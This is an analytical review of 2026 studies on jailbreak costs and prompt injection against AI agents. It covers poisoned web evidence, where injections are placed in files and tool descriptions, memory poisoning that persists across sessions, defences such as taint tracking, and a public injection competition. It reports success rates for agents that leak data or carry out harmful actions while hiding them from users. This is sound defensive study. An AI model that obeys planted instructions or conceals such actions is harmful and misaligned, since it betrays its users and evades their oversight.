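A price in dollars is easier to compare with what an attacker stands to gain. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report for the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate the price of a reusable jailbreak, which they define as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as explosives or cyberattacks. They combined 67 known techniques at random into 1,000 candidates and tested these on each company's leading model.

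They found 63 such jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average of $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also model someone who stops at the first success. This attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on about a hundred. The expected cost is approximately

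price per request × requests per candidate × candidates until a success × correction for duplicates

This gives a cost of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. The estimate excludes biology, where they found no reusable jailbreak for either model. Without the quick first test, searching the same candidates against the same target would cost roughly five to eleven times as much.

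Timm and colleagues give the same lower bound, $14,200 at 95% confidence, for every combination of model and field where no candidate worked, so it can't be used to tell whether Claude or GPT is harder to break. The bound also holds only for random search among these candidates. They excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which they consider particularly effective against the most robust models. Such an attack might cost less than $14,200 or succeed where random search never would.

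The largest omission from the dollar figures is expertise. One experienced tester chose 500 combinations by hand, and 385 (77%) worked on Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% in the random search. The figures also exclude the work of building the toolkit. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without their tools, the figures show only which models are harder to break, not what breaking them would cost.

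A reusable injection would also have other costs. These tests sent single requests to a chat model, whereas each test of an injection needs a full agent run, and the attacker still has to get the victim's agent to read the text.

### Counting near-duplicates

If an attacker finds ten working jailbreaks that are all variations on one idea, it is unclear whether to count ten weaknesses or one. The correction in Timm and colleagues' formula is an attempt to settle this. For each pair of jailbreaks, they divide the number of techniques the two share by the number that occur in either. For n equally promising jailbreaks with an average overlap of ρ, the effective number is

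n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correction for overlap counts ten jailbreaks as ten if they have nothing in common, as one if they are identical, and as 1.8 if their overlap is 0.5. In the last case, it makes the estimated cost 5.5 times as high.

The correction does not follow from the search whose effort it is supposed to measure. An attacker who draws candidates at random finds a working one equally soon whether or not the working ones are similar. The effective number is more informative about the defender's task, since one fix may stop all ten variations of a single idea.

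Developers train their models on the attacks that testers find, so it matters whether a large collection of duplicates helps defenders. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers from Canada, China and Sweden ran two attack programs on the same 560 tasks and retrained the target model on each program's results. One program found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. New attacks then hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with up to 11 for the model trained on the smaller collection.

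With only 40 tasks, some of this difference could be chance, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute the result at least partly to duplicates, because both programs tended to reuse a method once it had worked. The programs' built-in checks for variety measured wording, which an attacker can change without changing the method.

A high success rate can hide the same kind of repetition. When Damianakis and Psounis sorted successful injections into 34 techniques, more than 99% of those from Climbing the Hill shared one technique. Its successes covered 21 techniques, while the broad version of AutoPI covered 31 while succeeding in about half as many scenarios. This count favours AutoPI, which works through the same list of techniques that the researchers used for scoring. When they instead compared the injections' meanings numerically,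 without the list, PIMiner's successes across all scenarios were about as varied as AutoPI's, or more varied.

Trying many techniques can also hurt the attacker, because it leaves fewer attempts for each one. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test by Google in which an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts broke 40% of scenarios with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The attacker broke 64% when Google restricted it to a single technique. If an attacker tries many techniques and fails, that is therefore weak evidence that the model can resist any particular one.

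## Experiments that vary how much poisoned material the agent reads

More poisoned material makes an attacker stronger, as do more tries and better preparation. An attacker who can publish web pages may plant one page or five hundred. A budget could limit the number of planted items, their share of everything the agent reads, or the places where the attacker can write. Studies from the second half of 2026 tested all three kinds of limit and found that the number of planted items alone is a poor predictor of the harm they do.

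### False evidence and injected instructions

Planted material can mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 case in which a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and planted praise for it on the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. An agent that believes such false evidence still works on the user's task but gets it wrong, whereas an injected instruction redirects the agent to something the user never asked for, such as forwarding an email.

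The amount of poisoned material probably matters more for false evidence than for injected instructions. One instruction is enough if the agent obeys it, and more copies mainly give the attacker more chances. The agent has to weigh false evidence against genuine evidence, so the effect should depend on how much of each it reads.

Defences also differ in which of these attacks they cover. A runtime monitor that blocks unrequested tool calls could stop the forwarded email, but it would let through a recommendation for Apollo-9, because the user did ask for a recommendation. Certificates against a limited number of poisoned passages cover both kinds of attack, because they hold whatever the attacker writes in those passages.

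### From one planted document to five

In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a deep research agent with varying numbers of documents containing false evidence. Such an agent splits a question into subtasks, searches for sources on each, and combines what it finds into a long report. They used GPT Researcher, an open-source agent, with OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. For each of 25 questions, they chose a false account that the attacker wanted in the report and planted one to five documents supporting it.

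The score measures how much of the report the attacker affected. A language model extracts 30 claims from the report and marks those that match a claim in the planted documents. Claims that frame the whole topic count twice as much as simple statements of fact. A score of 26% therefore means that about a quarter of the extracted claims, by weight, match the planted documents, not that a quarter of the attacks succeeded.

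In one setting, the attacker's documents were in the agent's own document store, where they faced no competing evidence. In the other, they competed with real web search results. The software ranked planted and real documents together and kept only as many as the search had originally returned, so every planted document that got through pushed out a real one. These are the average scores, calculated from the published results for each category of question:

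| Planted documents | In the agent's own store | Among web search results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 24.6% | 15.8% |
| 5 | 28.0% | 26.4% |

Two poisoned documents did nearly as much as five without competing documents, but among search results the attacker needed all five to reach a similar level. Pan and colleagues describe this as a threshold, where a single document is weak but several that support one another can pass for agreement between independent sources. But the averages in the table fit a steady rise just as well, since the second document added 3.2 points and the next three added about 3.5 points each. A separate experiment with matching settings gave 14.1% for one document and 29.5% for five, so differences of two or three points may be noise.

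Pan and colleagues also designed the five documents as a set and always added them in the same order, so the fifth brought new content as well as more text. The scoring may also exaggerate the rise, because it takes ten claims from each planted document. A claim in the report therefore has 50 chances of a match when there are five documents, but only ten when there is one.

The quality of the documents mattered at least as much as their number. On a subset of ten questions, sets of five documents made with two earlier methods scored 18.8% and 23.0%, while five of the new ones scored 38.5%.

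### Documents that change the next search

A planted document can influence what the agent looks for next. To measure this, Pan and colleagues took the lists of subtasks that the agent had written in earlier runs, with either one or five planted documents, and made it work through those lists again. They then varied how many planted documents it could find along the way:

| Source of the subtasks | One document available | Five documents available |
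|---|---|---|
| Run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

When the subtasks came from a run with one planted document, adding four more made no difference, probably because the agent's searches were rarely about the documents' subject. When the subtasks came from a run with five planted documents, a single document was enough to produce a score of 22.8%. Five documents that are online when the agent plans its work are therefore far more dangerous than five that appear after it has planned.

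A defence that works on the planning step supports this interpretation. It repeats the user's original question to the agent whenever the agent writes follow-up questions. On the ten-question subset, it cut the score from 38.5% to 18.3%, even though all five documents were still available.

More rounds of research did not steadily increase the damage. With three planted documents, the score stayed between 13% and 16% at all four depths tested. But in deeper runs, more of the false material appeared as plain statements of fact and less as an obvious slant, which may make it harder for readers to notice.

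### Number or share

Pan and colleagues conclude that the planted documents' share of the retrieved pool matters more than their number. They base this on tests of two other research agents, DeerFlow and Perplexica, with the same ten questions and five documents each. DeerFlow scored 15.9% and Perplexica 7.5%, compared with 38.5% for GPT Researcher.

This comparison shows that the same number of planted documents can do very different amounts of damage. It doesn't show that the planted share is the reason, because the three agents also plan, filter and write differently. Perplexica scored low even though its smaller pool should have raised the planted share. Pan and colleagues attribute the low score to strict filtering, which removed nearly all the planted documents for some questions.

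Other results in the same study are better evidence that the score follows the share of planted material more closely than the number of planted documents. Among web search results, one planted document made up 23.7% of everything the agent retrieved, and five made up 52.3%. The number rose fivefold, while the share and the score both roughly doubled. A single document can make up so much of the total because the agent runs a new search for each subtask and may find the same document every time.

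One of the defences they tested also lowers the share of planted documents while keeping their number at five, by making the agent retrieve more documents. The score fell from 38.5% to 23.9%, though again on only ten questions.

A limit on the share of poisoned sources is harder to justify in advance than a limit on their number. The attacker decides how many pages to publish, but the share also depends on the search engine, the agent's queries and how many honest pages exist. Five planted pages would be a tiny share of the pages about Paris but might be all the pages about an invented product. A claim that an agent is safe while less than a fifth of its sources are poisoned therefore relies partly on assumptions about what else is on the web.

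### Planted pages and pages the agent saw

Bi and colleagues kept the number of planted pages fixed and recorded what each agent saw. They collected 72,039 ordinary web pages about eight kinds of product, such as sunscreen and power banks, and added 770 pages promoting 154 invented brands. Ten models answered the same 120 questions. A search returned only titles, addresses and dates, so the agent had to open a page to read it. A run counted as exposed if the agent saw an invented brand relevant to the question, either in a planted page's search result or in the page itself.

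The planted pages made up about 1.1% of the collection, but the published percentages are consistent with agents seeing them in about 60 of 120 runs for most models. Search engines return pages by relevance, so a small share of a collection can become a large share of what an agent sees.

Planting and delivery are therefore two different budgets. The planting budget limits what the attacker can write, which depends on money, accounts and access. The delivery budget limits what reaches the model, which also depends on the search engine and on the agent's own choices. Since no agent can recommend an invented brand it has never come across, the two combine simply here:

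chance of a bad recommendation = chance of exposure × chance of a bad recommendation once exposed

With its standard instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended an invented brand in 51.6% of exposed runs when the planted pages were at their most convincing. If half of all runs were exposed, the overall rate would be about 26%. A search engine that cut exposure to one run in twenty would lower the overall rate to 2.6% without any change to the model. Someone who saw only the overall rate could not tell whether the model or the search engine had improved.

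Recording exposure also helps to explain differences between attacks. Bi and colleagues made three versions of the 770 pages, with the same brands and false claims but increasingly convincing presentation. Averaged over the ten models, the rate of bad recommendations in exposed runs rose from 43% to 48% and then 51%. When the instructions warned the agent to be careful with unfamiliar brands and promotional claims, the rates were 29%, 36% and 39%. Because these rates leave out unexposed runs, the rise can't be due to more agents coming across the pages. Not every model followed the pattern: with the standard instructions, Qwen3.8-27B's rate rose from 27% to 45%, then fell to 32%.

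However, this study measures exposure only as yes or no. A run in which the agent saw one planted title counts the same as a run in which it read several planted pages, so the rates do not show how harm grows with the amount read.

Reading more can even help the agent. Bi and colleagues compared two models answering from the top pages of a single search with the same models searching and opening pages over several rounds. Both models recommended fewer invented brands when they could keep searching. The improvement remained among questions where the model had read a planted page in both setups, so avoiding those pages does not fully explain it.

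### The same injection in different places

Where an attacker can write may matter as much as how much they can write. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested injected instructions rather than false evidence. It put the same text in 36 places, including emails, reviews, calendar entries and code files, with one injection per run. Its success rates count only runs in which the agent read the injection.

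In coding tasks, an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed instructions in a project's README or TODO file 2.6 times as often, on average, as the same instructions in a code or data file. Below are its success rates for four of the seven attacker goals, with tool descriptions for comparison:

| Where the injection was | List all files | Add insecure database code | Copy the system's account file | Write discriminatory code |
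|---|---|---|---|---|
| README file | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% |
| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

An attacker who can write a tool's description has far more power over this agent than one who can edit a file in the project. The best file to poison depends on the attacker's goal. Injections in the README worked best for getting the agent to list files, but they never got it to produce discriminatory code, for which injections in code files worked slightly better. For the three goals not shown, which include deleting a system file, the agent obeyed an injection in a file at most 2% of the time.

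Guo and colleagues interpret these differences as a sign that agents trust some parts of the environment more than others. But in their coding tasks, the user asked the agent to look through the project first, including any documentation. Instructions in the README may therefore have seemed like part of the job, and the gap could be smaller when a user asks only for a bug fix.

Where an injection is placed also affects whether the agent reads it. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and TODO files in fewer than 5% of its runs, but opened code and data files in 77% to 88%. Injections in the README and TODO files often worked when Gemini read them, but an attacker who planted one there would usually fail because Gemini rarely opened those files. A defender who looked only at how often injections worked once read might protect the wrong files first.

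In office, travel and banking tasks, GPT-4o followed 55% to 64% of the injections on web pages and in reviews, compared with 19% to 36% of those in emails. Moving a fixed injection text from a random location to the available location where injections had succeeded most often raised its success rate from 38.8% to 77.1% on one set of tasks and from 25.6% to 34.7% on another. A budget of one poisoned item therefore allows a wide range of success rates unless it also specifies which items the attacker can write.

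Choosing where to place an injection takes some knowledge of the agent. When GPT-5.4 made the choice in these tasks, its first pick worked 42% of the time, compared with 53% for a simple ranking based on earlier test results.

The effect of placement is hard to measure on the most robust models because the fixed text rarely worked on them. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed it at most 2.6% of the time in any of the three kinds of task. Placement may still matter for these models under a stronger attack. In one set of tasks, three standard texts never worked on GPT-5.4, but an attack that Guo and colleagues had trained against GPT-4o succeeded in 33.3% of cases.

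### Position in a file and order of reading

Injections worked better at the end of a file or message than at the start. Against GPT-4o, they succeeded 51.2% of the time at the end and 39.5% at the start. Against GPT-5.4, the rates were 5.7% at the end and 2.3% at the start in office work with team chats and issue trackers, and 13.0% and 12.6% in coding, a difference too small to mean much.

The order in which the agent read its sources made little difference. Guo and colleagues took one task with four sources and tested all 24 possible orders in 1,440 runs with GPT-5.4. The injection succeeded 6.8% of the time when its source came first, and 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% when it came second, third and fourth. These differences are within the margin of error. The type of source seemed to matter somewhat more. The injection succeeded 6.9% of the time in Slack messages and 1.4% in Jira tickets, although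 the margins of error for these two rates just overlap. With one task, one model and such low rates, the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect.

These rates again leave out injections that the agent never read. When the test described earlier moved an injection to later turns, the agent often finished before reaching it. Both results would make sense if an item's position matters mainly because it affects whether the agent reads the item.

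Longer tasks were harder to attack. In coding, the average attack success rate was 23.8% for single tasks, 12.2% for tasks that combined two or three, and 10.7% for tasks that combined four or five. This may be partly because one poisoned file is a smaller share of the material in a longer task. But the longer tasks also gave the agent more work to do, which could also explain the drop.

### A test in which the agent always meets the attack

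In the September 2026 browser test mentioned earlier, Anthropic removed delivery as a variable by selecting 110 environments in which the model always encounters the injection. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded, across ten of the environments. With auto mode, which combines the injection probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, no attempt succeeded.

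The 2.64% success rate without safeguards is an estimate of how often the model obeys one of these injections once it encounters it, not of how often users' agents get hijacked. The latter also depends on how often agents encounter such attacks in ordinary use, which the test doesn't measure. If an agent encountered one in every 1,000 tasks, for example, about one task in 38,000 would be hijacked.

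Ordinary use could also be riskier than the test in some ways. The testers developed their attacks against an older model, but a real attacker might tailor attacks to the current one. An agent that reads hundreds of pages may encounter several injections in one task.

The setting without safeguards is also unavailable in Claude Cowork, the application tested, which always runs the probes, even when auto mode is off. A user who turns auto mode off therefore has more protection than in the 2.64% result and less than in the zero result. Anthropic reports no figure for probes without auto mode.

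Zero successes in 1,100 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.27% if the attempts were independent. But the ten attempts in each environment tend to succeed or fail together. If each of the 110 environments counts as one trial, up to 2.7% of similar environments could still be vulnerable.

The 2.64% also combines two very different rates, because of the fallback to older models. An older model took over in 16% of attempts, and attacks succeeded in about 12% of those, compared with 0.9% of the rest. The older models may not fully explain this difference, because the content that triggers the switch may differ from the content of other attacks.

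Forced delivery makes models easier to compare because every model faces the same attacks. When researchers let agents choose what to read and count only the runs in which the agent read poisoned material, each model's attack success rate covers a different selection of pages. A cautious agent that opens only convincing pages could have a higher rate than a careless one, even if attackers mislead it less often overall.

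## Experiments on long tasks and stored memory

An agent reads more the longer it works, and one that keeps a memory may act on something it read weeks earlier. Both could help an attacker, but most injection tests use tasks too short to show this. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that the average user task takes 3.5 steps in AgentDojo and a single step in two other common benchmarks.

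Researchers also have no single measure of length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which the agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two external changes, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. A run can be long simply because of repeated failures, which can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

### More turns for the attacker

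*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that unfold over several turns, using 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments. In two of its five attack types, the attacker is the agent's own user, so these are closer to jailbreaks than to injections. In intent hijacking, the user talks the agent into a harmful task over a long conversation, and in tool chaining, the user reaches a harmful result through steps that each look harmless.

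In the other three types, the attacker writes text that the agent reads while it works for someone else. Task injection adds the attacker's task to the user's. Objective drifting gradually changes what the agent aims for, for example from the cheapest product to a particular brand. Memory poisoning plants false information that the agent stores and uses later. The table gives the share of test cases in which these attacks succeeded, with a standard one-shot injection for comparison:

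| Agent's model | One-shot injection | Task injection | Objective drifting | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 82% | 93% | 92% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 | 51% | 87% | 67% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 80% | 79% | 63% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 22% | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 43% | 16% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 39% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every task injection but failed in 39% of the memory cases, so resistance to injections within a session is weak evidence of how an agent will behave once false information is in its memory. The published average for GPT-5.1 over all five attack types is 69.9%, but this appears to leave out task injection. Including task injection lowers the average to 60.2%.

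Attacks succeeded more often as the number of turns increased. The success rate of task injection against GPT-4o rose from 0% with no turns to about 80% with five, and against Qwen-3 it levelled off near 90% after three. Optimising the attacker's text for more steps also helped, but more gradually. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the number of turns matters more than the amount of optimisation.

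That conclusion depends on what counts as a turn. Each turn of a task injection shows the agent another poisoned text, so the experiment varies the amount of poisoned material along with time. The attack also splits its goal into parts and may be unable to finish until it has delivered them all. Adding a turn requires control over what the agent reads next, whereas adding an optimisation step requires only computation.

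The comparison with one-shot injections also doesn't separate the effects of the longer attack's several advantages. The one-shot attack was a fixed text from 2024, while the longer attack could adapt to the agent's actions and responses at every turn. Few outsiders who plant text on a web page can watch an agent that closely.

Some existing defences worked against the longer attacks. A detector that looks for injected instructions cut the success rate of task injection from 80% to 13% with GPT-4o and from 93% to 7% with Qwen-3. *ROPE* (2026), a defence that tracks where each value came from, cut task injection to 0% with the three models tested. The detector helped less against memory poisoning, where the success rate fell from 63% to 32% with GPT-4o and only from 48% to 41% with Qwen-3.

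### Two distances between an injection and an action

Hossain and Haldar (2026) argue in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* that the number of steps between an agent reading an injection and taking a later action, such as sending an email, can be a misleading measure of protection. If the agent saves a note at step 6 and reads it at step 24, the note is 18 steps old, but its text is in the agent's context again.

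They therefore compute two distances from the log of each run. Sequence distance is the number of steps between the injection and a sensitive action, such as sending an email. Influence distance is the shortest path between the same two events when the path may also use recorded links:

- from saving a piece of stored data to reading it again
- from a tool result that contains an identifier to a later call that uses it
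- between tool calls that the agent issued in one message
- from a tool call to its result

The links only add routes, so influence distance is never larger than sequence distance. In a worked example with 26 events, the injection came 16 steps before the agent sent an email, but the shortest path between them had only five hops.

In 360 runs on long tasks, influence distance was smaller than distance in steps for 96.9% of the 454 pairs of an injection and a sensitive action. The median influence distance was 12 hops, compared with a median of 23 steps. A short path means that the log connects the injection to the action, but not that the injected text influenced the action.

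The attack succeeded in these shares of runs:

| Model | Long tasks | Banking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.9% (62 of 90) | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0% (45 of 90) | 74.1% (40 of 54) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.1% (1 of 90) | 0% (0 of 141) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% (0 of 90) | 0.7% (1 of 144) |

The banking figures correct an error in an earlier version of the analysis, which gave "true" the same meaning in the banking and long-task results. AgentDojo's banking test returns "true" when an attack succeeds, while the test for the long tasks returns "true" when the agent stays secure.

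The choice of model affected attack success far more than either distance did. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.6 had the same median influence distance, 14 hops, but attacks succeeded in 69% of runs with GPT-4o and in none with Sonnet 4.6.

Hossain and Haldar also ran a regression on the 274 pairs from the two OpenAI models. Each extra step lowered the odds of success by about 10% when the influence distance also grew by one step. If the influence distance stays the same, the coefficients imply a fall of about 4%, though the gap between step count and influence distance had no statistically significant effect. Attacks that worked through a saved note had about three times the odds of success of attacks that aimed for an immediate action.

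Even this weak protection may be partly an artefact. An immediate attack that succeeds produces a sensitive action right after the injection, but if it fails, the sensitive action left to measure may be the user's own email, much later in the run. Success may therefore cause the short distance, rather than the reverse. The 274 pairs are also not independent, because they come from at most 180 runs.

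To test practical use, Hossain and Haldar simulated a rule that blocks any sensitive action too close to untrusted text. With a limit of two, influence distance caught five attacks that sequence distance missed and blocked no additional harmless actions. Five attacks are too few to rule out chance. With a limit of ten, influence distance caught 71 more attacks but also blocked 34 more of the 73 harmless actions.

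### One email and a hundred harmless sessions

Stored memory lets an injection outlast the run in which the agent read it. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated email assistant. The assistant reads one malicious email, then completes up to 100 harmless sessions. In the next session, the user sends a message about something private, such as their health or taxes. The attack succeeds only if the assistant then emails all the personal details in that message to the attacker.

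The results after 100 harmless sessions depended on how the assistant remembers. The attacks on GPT-5 were ones optimised for GPT-5-mini:

| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts that the assistant edits | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Facts that a second model extracts | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Search over past conversations | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Recent history kept in full | 100% | 60% | 35% |
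| No memory | 5% | 0% | 0% |

With Gemini, the attack's success rate was high immediately after the poisoning and showed no clear trend over the 100 sessions. But chance strongly affected the results. When Das and colleagues shuffled the order of the harmless sessions 20 times for the assistant that keeps its recent history, the attack succeeded every time in 14 of the orders and much less often in the rest. Each rate in the table averages 60 runs, but all are multiples of 5%. This suggests that repeated runs of the same case usually agreed and that the effective sample is closer to 20.

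The attacker delivers only one email but knows the assistant's instructions, tools and memory design. Before sending it, they may test up to 320 versions on a copy of the system, in 40 rounds of eight.

### How long the effect lasts

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, tested persistence on two real agent programs, OpenClaw and Claude Code, both running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash rather than on Claude. After poisoning the memory, they had the agent answer up to five harmless questions about other documents before giving it the task that should trigger the attack. They report no consistent decline, and some individual results did stay flat or rise. But the averages over the four kinds of task, calculated from their published rates, fall at every point:

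| Harmless interactions in between | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 71% |
| 1 | 83% | 64% |
| 3 | 79% | 62% |
| 5 | 77% | 57% |

After five harmless interactions, attack success was lower than at the start in all eight combinations of program and task. Most of the decline came from forms on Claude Code, where success fell from 87% to 50%, and emails on OpenClaw, where it fell from 37% to 10%. Harmless interactions can therefore weaken the effect of poisoned memory, but five are far from enough to remove it.

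*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a defence that learns security rules from past runs. Poisonings after the first successful one had no further effect. Later harmless use weakened the effect, and the success rate for legitimate requests recovered to about 60–65%. But the false rule stayed in memory, and the case the attacker had targeted remained affected. The attack could not start with three current models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, because they did not follow the original injection.

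### Writing, retrieving and acting

An attack through memory works only if the agent stores the false entry, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured these stages separately. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 meant to influence its actions. Once an agent had retrieved a false memory, it did what the attacker wanted in 60–89% of cases, depending on the model. With all three stages combined, the attack changed the assistant's behaviour in 41–74% of conversations and succeeded in up to 66% of agent tasks.

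Measuring the stages separately shows where a model is strong, but the rates for later stages can be misleading. Pulipaka and colleagues tested those stages with the same number of false memories for every model, including models that rarely store one. A high rate of acting on false memories matters less if the model almost never stores them.

The design of an agent's memory also affects how easily an attacker can poison it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares OpenClaw with Hermes, an agent that loads its stored memory into its standing instructions at the start of every session. An attacker who plants a memory in Hermes therefore doesn't have to get it retrieved later, and Hermes was much easier to poison than OpenClaw.

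A test that stops at the end of the session can miss most of the leaks an attack causes. When Huang and colleagues ran Claude Code with Qwen3-Max as its model, the attack leaked information in the same session in only 6.4% of trials. But the agent stored the malicious rule in 61.7% of trials, and a stored rule caused a leak in a later session 70.0% of the time.

### Why a limit per episode fails

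Suppose a developer claims that an agent is safe if an attacker poisons at most one item per episode. The malicious email uses up that budget in the session where the agent reads it. The attacker adds nothing in later sessions, so the claim implies that the agent is safe in them, although the stored entry can still cause a leak. Certificates for whole episodes, like those for game-playing programs, do not solve this problem because they assume that the attacker left nothing behind in an earlier episode.

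The developer could instead count a stored entry as a poisoned item each time the agent retrieves it. The limit would then measure how many poisoned items the agent reads in each session, but it would no longer measure the attacker's effort, since one email, once stored, could supply an item to every session.

False entries can also accumulate. One of the memory systems that Das and colleagues tested retrieves the ten most relevant facts. An attacker who gets one false fact stored each month adds at most one new item per episode, but after five months, half of the ten retrieved facts could be false, and even a vote over separate answers would then offer no guarantee.

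An agent can multiply poisoned memory entries by itself. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that act on a poisoned entry, store a record of what they did and later retrieve that record too, which the paper calls propagation. A certificate that counts poisoned entries in memory therefore can't assume that one email produces only one entry.

MemoryDojo tracks a single poisoned tool result through series of up to 60 tasks on five memory systems, all of which were vulnerable. Its two measures of success both exclude the session in which the injection arrived. Behavioural reach is the share of runs in which the agent serves the attacker in at least one later session. Task-level reach is the share of all later sessions in which the agent serves the attacker. These correspond to the rates per scenario and per attempt, except that the attacker makes only one attempt,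 which later sessions repeat without further action by the attacker.

The difference can be large. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of storing a malicious instruction from an email and, when it does, follows it in 20% of the next 59 sessions. The behavioural reach is about 10% and the task-level reach is 2%, but the attacker can expect 1.2 harmful sessions per email because each stored instruction causes about 12.

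### What memory defences cost

Preventing an agent from storing a malicious rule is more effective than warning it after the rule is stored. Huang and colleagues reminded agents not to store rules from outside sources or act on stored ones without the user's confirmation. In calendar tasks, the reminder reduced the storage rate for malicious rules to between 0% and 7% when they came from images and PDFs, but only to 67% on OpenClaw and 84% on Claude Code when they came from plain text. Once a rule was in memory, the reminder had almost no effect, and about 97% of attacks still succeeded.

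Das and colleagues tested stricter rules enforced outside the model. Storing only the user's own messages reduced attack success to between 0% and 10%, but the assistant could no longer reliably remember its own earlier suggestions. Cutting each memory entry to 80 characters was less effective, because a short malicious instruction can still fit. With this limit, attack success stayed at 85% for Gemini with the editable list.

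The strictest rule provably stops the attack. Software marks a session as tainted when the assistant reads its inbox or retrieves a tainted memory, and it also taints everything the session stores after that. A tainted session can't send email. The attack requires the assistant to retrieve the malicious entry in a new session and then send an email. But the assistant stored that entry after reading the inbox, so the entry is tainted, and retrieving it taints the new session and blocks the email.

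The argument does not depend on the wording of the emails, their number or the time since they arrived, so it needs no limit per episode. But the software must track every route from the inbox to memory, and it protects only against the actions it blocks. The assistant also can't reply to an email it has just read. With Gemini and search over past conversations, its average score on ordinary tasks fell from 99% to 71%.

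### Whether longer tasks are more exposed

In coding tasks, Guo and colleagues found the opposite of what AgentLAB might lead one to expect, with success falling as tasks got longer. These results do not conflict, because each study lengthened something different:

| Study | What became longer | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | The user's task, with one fixed injection | Fell from 23.8% to 10.7% |
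| Hossain and Haldar | The steps between injection and action | Fell slightly |
| Jiang and colleagues | The attacker's series of turns | Rose from 0% to about 80% for task injection on GPT-4o |
| Huang and colleagues | Harmless interactions after the memory write | Fell from 80% to 67% on average |
| Das and colleagues | Harmless sessions after the memory write | No clear trend |

More time seems to help the attacker little unless they can use it to deliver more text, or the agent keeps what it has read until a suitable occasion arises.

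The choice of files may also explain part of the decline that Guo and colleagues measured, if the published averages give each file equal weight. Injections in documentation files worked best, and a project has only one or two of those, however many other files it contains. If the success rate for each kind of file did not change with task length, a project with two documentation files would average about 17% with one other file and about 12% with six.

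Those averages count only injections that the agent read, but a longer task gives it more opportunities to read one. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each part of a task that the agent reads a poisoned file. A task with one part would then be hijacked about 0.24% of the time, and a task with four or five parts about 0.48%. The long task is twice as risky as a single short one, but only about half as risky as doing the same parts in separate runs. This comparison assumes each run starts afresh. If the agent keeps a memory between runs, a poisoned file in the first run can also affect all the others.

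## Public competitions and attacks on deployed agents

In laboratory tests, researchers decide how many attempts and how much preparation an attacker gets. People who enter public competitions or plant injections for deployed agents decide for themselves how hard to try, so their choices give some idea of real attackers' budgets.

### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes over three weeks for prompt injections against 13 models from nine developers. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and graphical interfaces. The organisers hid the models' names so that nobody could pick a target by reputation, and asked developers to switch off any filters around the models.

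The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, excluding four pilot scenarios. In the remaining 37 scenarios, participants succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 and against Opus in 13. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of about 320 per scenario, so in most scenarios it withstood a few hundred attempts by people who could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger.

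An attack usually counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final response did not reveal the attack to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model then checked the response. In seven scenarios, the organisers checked only the action.

The second check, on the response, made a large difference. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the second check, which gives the published 8.5%. For Opus, only 24% of the cases with a harmful action passed the second check, so the model must have carried out the action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini therefore looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus if the attack has to stay hidden, but only about eight times as vulnerable if it doesn't. The lower ratio is more relevant for an instant bank transfer, because the money has gone even if the user notices.

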